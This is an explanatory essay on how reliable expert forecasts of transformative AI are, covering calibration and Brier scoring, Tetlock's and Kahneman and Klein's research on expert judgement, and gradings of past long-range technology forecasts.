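# How reliable are expert forecasts of transformative AI?

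## What makes a forecast reliable, and why AI is a hard case

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and company heads regularly predict when it, or something close to it, will arrive, and their dates range from the next few years into the next century. Governments and investors plan around those dates. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd reviewed five kinds of expert forecast on a related question, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He concluded that none of the forecasts looked especially reliable. Whether he is right depends on what makes any forecast reliable and how much of that applies to an event that has never happened.

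### What the forecasts are about

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky set out the term "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined it by its effects, so a system could qualify even if it lacked many abilities people have. For example, an AI that only did science would qualify if it did it well enough to remake the economy.

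The definition is hard to pin down. It is far from obvious, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects, what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, admitted that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. Forecasters often put a number in its place, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of that review and the researchers checked it.)

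Surveys of AI researchers use narrower targets. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and asked most of them one of two questions. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about full automation of labour, which is reached once machines could fully carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A world in which machines could do all work but no firm had yet bought one would therefore count as having both, but not yet transformative AI, because the machines would not have changed anything.

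The respondents' 50% dates for HLMI and full automation of labour lay about seventy years apart, although the two terms sound nearly the same. Specialists also get the definitions wrong. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the wording of the question rules out. In a later chapter they define HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey wording and sets a much lower bar than performing every task.

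Forecasts should distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in ordinary products, and when it has a measurable effect on jobs or output. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" can therefore both turn out to be right.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the most useful ones give probabilities by year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a good specimen. The institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful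 non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%. Supposing it happens, the median expert put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplied through, that comes to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (Only roughly, because these are medians of separate answers.)

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away, and within a year he had moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He attached no probability to those dates, so if 2029 passes without AGI, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was, since he might have meant 90% or 40%. He also acknowledged that he had chosen urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which is a reasonable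 aim but a different one from forecasting.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

Calibration is also easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated by the end of the year, but won't have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones and give the likely ones higher probabilities.

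*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a single score that depends on both. In the version commonly used today, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

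Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same five events, two of which happen. Anna knows only that about 40% of such events occur, so she says 40% each time.

| Event | Happened? | Anna | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
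| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.16** |

Anna's calibration is exact because she gave every event a 40% chance and two in five happened. Ben's is worse, since only two in three of the events he put at 80% happened, and none of those he put at 20% did. One bad mistake, on event 3, accounts for four-fifths of his total penalty. He still scores comfortably better than Anna because, unlike her, he could partly distinguish the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

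But five events are far too few to trust the ranking. If event 2 had gone the other way, Anna would have scored 0.20 and Ben 0.28.

Brier illustrated his score with ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs to 2, and his figures must be halved to compare them with Anna's and Ben's.) In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the stated probabilities were related to how often rain fell but did not match the frequencies, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. A listener can also correct for this kind of mismatch. If rain follows half of someone's "80%" forecasts, the listener can treat "80%" as "50%". Adjusting Anna's forecasts would not make them informative, because she says 40% every time.

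Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not play, and a line of algebra shows that he found one. Say a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when the forecaster announces the probability she believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating her confidence or hedging. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from luck, which would affect even someone who knew the true odds. Over hundreds of questions, the luck evens out.

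### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the technology but may have no practice in forecasting. The AI researchers in the big surveys are domain experts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in a tournament for the US intelligence community. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project took the top 2% of its volunteers each year and put them on teams together for the next year. If these people had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but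 *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not in either of two consecutive years, over hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions. So forecasting skill exists and persists. However, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) notes that the tournament's horizons, meaning the time between a forecast and the date it was about, ran from a few weeks to several months, so superforecasters did not earn the title by predicting events decades away.

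Some forecasting rules involve no judgement. The no-change rule predicts that today's value will stay the same. Trend extrapolation continues the measured past trend. For example, if the best score on a test has risen by ten points a year and now stands at 60, the rule gives 70 for next year. These simple rules serve as the yardstick for expert forecasts. An expert who cannot beat them may know a great deal about the technology, but that knowledge has not improved the forecast.

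In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had resolved. On those questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the two rules. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Rules that assume more of the same do well on such questions, but they would do much worse on a question about a sudden, large change such as an industrial revolution.

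Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI knowledge should get against forecasting skill when the question is AGI.

### An event that nobody has scored

The methods above all depend on resolved questions, and there are none for the arrival of AGI or transformative AI. The first calibration problem Sarma and colleagues list for the field is that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody can rank forecasters by how well they predicted it.

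Some people now say that AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that it had, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of his company's new model GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so their statements can't be used to score anyone's forecast. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI, roughly, as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest models "almost" there.

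Even an undisputed arrival of AGI would be only limited evidence of who forecasts well. The 2022 tournament has a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave it 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters score 0.98 on that question and the experts 0.83, both very poor scores. If he does not, both score almost zero. Either way, this is a single question, and one question out of five was enough to reverse the ranking of Anna and Ben. Giving probabilities for many years doesn't solve the problem, because a single arrival date settles all of them.

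Any trust in an AI timeline therefore has to rest on evidence from forecasts that people have been able to check, and there are three sources of it. The first is long-range predictions about other technologies, made long enough ago to compare with what happened, although Sarma and colleagues doubt that historical analogies are worth much for something unprecedented. The second is short-range forecasts about AI itself, such as next year's score on some test. These concern the right technology, but a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and hopeless at predicting the end of human labour. The third is research on judgement, in which psychologists have asked what conditions allow experts in any field to become accurate, and whether those conditions hold for AI forecasting.

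How much forecasters can learn from the past also depends on how old the technology is, and AI's age depends on what one counts as AI. The research field got its name at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes it seventy years old in 2026. Deep learning at scale, the training of large many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is about fourteen years old. It dates from about 2012, when such a network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and most current forecasts, go back to about 2018 and are about eight years old. Many of the experts have worked in the field for less time than that. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey, in late 2023, had worked in their area of AI for five years.

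## When expert judgement becomes accurate

Long experience makes some professionals very accurate, but others become confident without becoming accurate. Psychologists who watched firefighters and nurses at work tended to admire expert judgement, while those who tested judgement in experiments tended to distrust it. Gary Klein was in the first group and Daniel Kahneman in the second. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreements and found few.

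### A regular environment and quick feedback

Klein found that fire commanders hardly ever compare options. A commander thinks of one plan, runs through it in his head and acts on it unless he spots a flaw. The plan is usually good because he has seen or imagined many similar fires in more than a decade of work. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could likewise tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't explain how at first, so researchers took them through particular cases and worked out which signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

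In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that two conditions separate the nurses from the young Kahneman. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must be able to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A burning building very likely gives some warning before it collapses, and the fire commander soon finds out whether he read it correctly. There is probably no public warning that a share is about to rise, because traders would already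 have bought it. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so practice can't make up for a lack of regularity.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they can learn which bets pay over time. Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. (A forecast of rapid AI progress that attracted enough investment could fulfil itself in a similar way.)

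All this concerns intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without conscious reasoning. A researcher who builds a spreadsheet of computing costs is reasoning consciously, but she still has to choose what goes into it, and she too needs a way to find out whether she chose well.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different occupations. He found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts did well when they judged things rather than people's behaviour, and when their tasks were stable, repetitive and gave feedback.

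Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both his lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It also causes overconfidence, because neither the professional nor her clients can easily tell where her skill stops.

In noisy environments, simple formulas tend to do at least as well as experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which the formula did better in 63, the human did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. The formulas do better largely because they always give the same answer for the same evidence. In one experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a psychologist fitted a formula to each clinician's own diagnoses. On new cases, the formula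 was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, even though it contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked.

### Tetlock's experts

Politics offers few of the conditions that make experts accurate, and Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years measuring how people forecast it before he published *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 predictions, according to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. (WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number of predictions above 82,000. Each question had three possible outcomes, so the larger figure probably counts each outcome separately.)

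In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Tetlock questioned experts. A question might ask whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock compared the answers with giving each outcome a one-third chance, as if a chimpanzee were choosing by throwing darts, and with rules that predicted more of the same.

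The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple forecasting rules. More sophisticated statistical models beat all of these by a wide margin. The experts typically had doctorates and averaged twelve years in their fields, but those with more experience weren't more accurate, and experts forecast no better inside their specialities than outside them. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that in politics and economics, extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively.

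Tetlock's experts did better than the Berkeley undergraduates he also tested, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful", so his results don't prove that experts know nothing, as people often claim. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2007), objected that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees, Tetlock's stand-in for random guessing. Tetlock deliberately left out questions whose answers every expert would know, and offering three sensible ranges helped the chimpanzee a lot by ruling out absurd guesses, such as growth of a million per cent. Caplan is right that the format favoured the chimpanzee, but the experts also lost to extrapolation.

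The more accurate experts differed from the others in how they thought. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained everything with one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and often said "however". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and some narrowly beat the extrapolation rules. When an outcome contradicted their view, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs 19%. According to the investment site CXO Advisory's summary of the book, hedgehogs were notably weak at long-term forecasts within their own fields. AI Impacts lists similar traits among the best volunteers in the later Good Judgment Project. They were more open-minded, updated more often and deliberated longer, and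 they benefited from training in probability and from working in teams.

Averaging the hedgehogs' forecasts cancelled out their extreme mistakes, so the average was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the foxes' average.

Even foxes overestimated probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios, which matters for anyone who thinks about AI this way. Tetlock asked some experts about the breakup of Canada, first as a plain question and then split into many detailed storylines. Their probabilities added up to 100% for the plain question, but for the storylines they added up to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. The experts gave each storyline too high a probability because it seemed plausible on its own.

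The experts also resisted the feedback they did get. Many remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had. Others said that they had made the safer mistake, or that the trend they predicted needed more time to appear. Some said they had nearly been right, though almost none of the experts accepted that excuse from a rival.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock disagrees with Kahneman and Klein, who took his results to mean that long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible". Most of the forecasts in his 2005 book covered one to five years, so they didn't directly test accuracy over longer horizons. But he had also asked a few experts to forecast further ahead, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored those forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

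In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, mostly countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work. The non-specialists were well-educated people from other fields.

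| Question | Years ahead | Rule: nothing changes | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Most of the listed changes never happened, so always predicting no change would also earn a very good Brier score. The fair comparison is with that rule. The nuclear specialists tied with it at five years and easily beat it at 10 and 25. Specialists had given the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72%, and non-specialists had given them 52%. For the countries that didn't, specialists had given 9% and non-specialists 13%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage at any horizon.

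Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and error grew about two and a half times as fast per year for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, and the rule's score got worse too. On borders, the specialists' error was about 60% of the rule's at five years and 65% at 25, so their advantage hardly shrank.

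Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their subject important. The nuclear specialists did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, but by less than the non-specialists.

Knowledge helped forecasters predict the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues favour the explanation that the steps to a nuclear weapon follow from well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has comparable principles for when a country will split. This may be too simple, because one forecaster's reasoning contained at least as much politics as physics. He wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North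 Korea did so in 2006.

The study was very small, with four specialists taking part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, and their successes all concerned India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. They showed that specialists can forecast 25 years ahead more accurately than both outsiders and a simple rule, but not how often this happens. Even in this study, it did not happen on most of the questions.

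Another of their results bears on forecasts of unprecedented events. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. Had one been used, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

The forecasters also had trouble extending a probability over longer periods. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a 10% chance in every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later probabilities by less than this formula required. The chance of transformative AI may not be constant, but anyone who gives probabilities for several dates has to make a similar calculation.

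### Ranges that are too narrow

An expert can answer a question about a date or quantity with a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. If she is well calibrated, nine in ten of these ranges will contain it.

The ranges experts give are usually much too narrow. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from financial executives over ten years. The executives' ranges should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time. If their errors were roughly bell-shaped, their 90% ranges would have contained it about 45% of the time. Stock returns are among the hardest things to predict, so experts in other fields may do better. But the executives could have allowed for that by giving wider ranges.

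Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence in a judgement comes mostly from how well the pieces of evidence fit together, and much less from how good the evidence is. Five weak arguments that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 can feel like strong support for that date, even if all five rest on the same assumption.

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to correct for this when a decision depends on a panel of experts. Besides the questions that matter, he asks each expert about ten or more test questions from the same field, to which he knows the answers and the experts don't. For each one the expert gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with even chances on either side, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below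 her low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. Cooke measures how far the actual shares *s* differ from these expected shares *p* over *N* questions with

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

and standard statistical tables turn the result into the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

Suppose Carla and Dan each answer 20 test questions. Carla's true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four bands, exactly the split expected of a well-calibrated expert, so the formula gives 0 and the probability is 1. Dan's fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of them lie outside his 90% ranges. The formula gives about 20, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. Cooke multiplies this probability by a measure of how informative the ranges are and uses the product as the expert's weight. The second measure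 stops experts from earning a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Dan gets almost no weight, even if his ranges are narrow.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, evaluated the method on 530 experts and 580 test questions. Compared with simply averaging the experts' middle values, weighting the experts by performance and then taking the middle of the combined range improved the predictions by 65%. Combining the ranges with equal weights already improved them by 46%. So most of the gain came from using everyone's uncertainty, and a smaller part from listening more to the better experts. (Cooke was also marking his own method.)

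A panel on AI timelines would have to weight experts by their answers to test questions on things like next year's chip prices or exam scores, so experts who are good at short-range forecasting would get more weight.

### What AI researchers get to learn from

People who train AI models work in good conditions for learning. They change the training data or network size, start a small run, and often see from a numerical score within hours or days whether the model makes fewer errors. They can repeat this hundreds of times in a career. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, their hunches about which changes will work deserve some trust.

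An expert who predicts that machines will do all human work by 2046 has to wait twenty years to find out whether she was right. Even a forty-year career has room for only two such forecasts, one after the other. At least half of the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey had not worked in their area of AI long enough to see a ten-year forecast of their own come due. When the date arrives, the result may still be unclear. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vague wording as one reason old forecasts are often impossible to grade. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on the long-term judgements of financiers and intelligence analysts as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", a description that fits AI timelines at least as well.

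This makes the researcher's everyday success a poor guide to the accuracy of her timeline, and possibly a misleading one. She earned her confidence on tasks with fast feedback, and she has no way of knowing where to stop applying it. Arguing with other forecasters may not help much either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing long-run threats, including AI, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much.

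But the nuclear specialists forecast well 25 years ahead, and they had probably never had a forecast that long scored either. Their understanding of how countries get bombs may have made up for the lack of feedback, and AI researchers' understanding of how models improve might do the same. AI researchers also have information that outsiders lack. Someone at a leading company may have seen the results of a model that the public will meet in six months, and may know which ideas her colleagues will try next and how much computing power they will have.

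Unpublished results give forecasters an advantage for months, perhaps a year, until the company releases the model and everyone can test it. Knowledge of what companies plan to try should help for somewhat longer, probably one to three years, which is the time it takes to build the data centres and run the experiments. Only a fairly small number of people at a few companies have either kind of knowledge, and many of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed would have had neither.

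Only causal knowledge could support a forecast twenty years ahead. By 1997 five countries had openly had nuclear weapons for decades, so the specialists knew what a country needed to build one and could check how much of it Iraq or North Korea had. Nobody has built transformative AI, and researchers disagree about whether present methods need only more computing power or are missing something, so they have no agreed list of requirements to check progress against. Even a complete technical list would leave out whether firms buy the machines, whether governments permit them and how fast the rest of the economy adjusts. Those questions look more like the ones about borders, on which the specialists were no better than other educated people even five years ahead.

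## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

Many long-range forecasts about technologies other than AI have passed their target dates. Researchers have gathered several collections of these forecasts and counted how many came true. The share ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of the gap comes from differences in how they counted.

### The main gradings

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific technology didn't help. People were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of new technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves.

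The most famous collection is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and the panel judged fewer than half correct. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the highest-rated forecasts, which included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and television broadcasts from satellites to homes. The panel gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation, cheap defences against ballistic missiles and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

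Albright's scale ran from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), with 2 for "Okay" (a good prediction that came true) and 3 for "Not Yet". A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower, so the result depended partly on how much the judges admired it. If four of the eight judges said "Bingo" and four said "Not Yet", the forecast passed, even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. It would have failed if the first four had said "Okay".

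Military forecasters seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 that five authors made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel. Graders, who could give partial credit, gave the statements an average score of 0.76 out of 1.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), a study done for the US Department of Defense, covers about 300 forecasts that each named a year. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, a 1990 forecast of a technology arriving in 2000 succeeded if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the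 longer ones.

Mullins, one of the co-authors, followed up for Open Philanthropy with *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covered horizons of ten years or more and subjects including population, energy and the economy. It found that forecasts from trend analysis were more accurate than those from expert opinion, and that economic forecasts were the least accurate. Beyond ten years, a longer horizon made no difference to the success rate. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so this result doesn't show that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

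In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions separately over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 Delphi study in which the panel predicted nine developments in mental health care and ruled out nine others. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably had some forecasting skill, but 18 predictions are too few to measure how much.

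| Grading | What people forecast | Horizon | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American technology and its effects, 1890–1940 | Varied | Wise | Under half fulfilled or on the way |
| Albright | 100 innovations, in 1967 | 33 years | Eight experts from industry and universities | About 45% right |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, in the 1990s | 20–30 years | Ten senior US Army scientists | Average mark 0.76 |
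| Fye | About 300 technology events | Mostly under 20 years | The research team | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 events and quantities, from 16 reports | 10 years or more | The research team | Better than uninformed guesses; trends beat experts |

(The collections overlap a little, because *The Year 2000* is also one of Mullins's 16 reports.)

### How the scoring rules change the result

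Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Under Fye's rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 succeeded only if the technology arrived between about 2013 and 2027. If the technology appeared in 2005, the forecast would therefore succeed under Kott and Perconti's rule but fail under Fye's. This probably explains a good part of the difference between 76% and 14%, though nobody has regraded one collection of forecasts by the other's rule.

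Kott and Perconti's own accuracy figure also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. It is 73% if a forecast must earn more than half marks, and 81% if half marks are enough. They got 89% when they counted every forecast that pointed towards research still active and promising, a standard that can include forecasts of machines nobody has managed to build.

Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. Two authors expected a combat aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft, while another said that no laser weapons would be available on ground or air platforms. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. Such forecasts can't all come true, so the average accuracy of several authors is a poor guide to how far to trust any one of them.

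### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts, including the type of technology and the source of the forecast. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers concluded that quantitative methods, such as continuing a measured trend, are best for predicting when something will happen. They found experts best at predicting whether it will happen, because expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, even if at the wrong time.

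In a larger extension of the project, the researchers checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that numerical trends predicted dates better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy, a trade blog.

It makes sense that experts would be better at predicting whether a technology will appear than when. An engineer may know that nothing in physics rules out a machine and that three laboratories are working on it, but this helps her much less in predicting when the money will arrive or how many prototypes will fail. "Whether" is also an easier question when it has no deadline, because a plausible invention could appear at any time in the future. It can be easier still if one working example is enough. Mullins counts a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as fulfilled because somebody had built one.

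The comparison on dates isn't entirely fair either, because questions weren't assigned to the two methods at random. People use trend methods where they have data, which usually means technologies that improve steadily, and ask experts about the rest. Some of the quantitative methods' advantage may therefore come from having easier questions.

Past technology forecasts are a problem for AI timelines because expert surveys ask for dates, and timing is the part of a forecast that experts have done worst. A researcher who predicts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for 2046 may be right that it is coming but wrong about the date by decades.

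Fye and Mullins both found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no standard correction to apply, such as adding ten years to whatever the experts say. This finding probably makes forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were, because researchers can measure an error in years only for events that have happened. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation by 2000 is already more than 25 years too early, but it can't be included in the average error until human hibernation happens.

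### What a hit rate leaves out

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for lessons in old forecasting exercises and was disappointed. He explains that the usual accuracy percentages are hard to interpret even when the graders were careful.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964 a long-range study at RAND predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks qualify if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast failed if it means billions. The same study predicted that automation would progress by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer or a program that passes IQ tests would count. A grader who knows about the internet can also easily read it into the prediction about central data storage, although the forecaster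 may have meant something quite different.

Precise forecasts cause fewer problems, but graders still have to decide how much error to allow. A 1972 report forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, and graders could disagree about whether that is close enough. Other forecasts cannot be graded because the evidence is missing. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts specific enough to check but could establish the outcomes of only 57%, so the published results leave out the rest.

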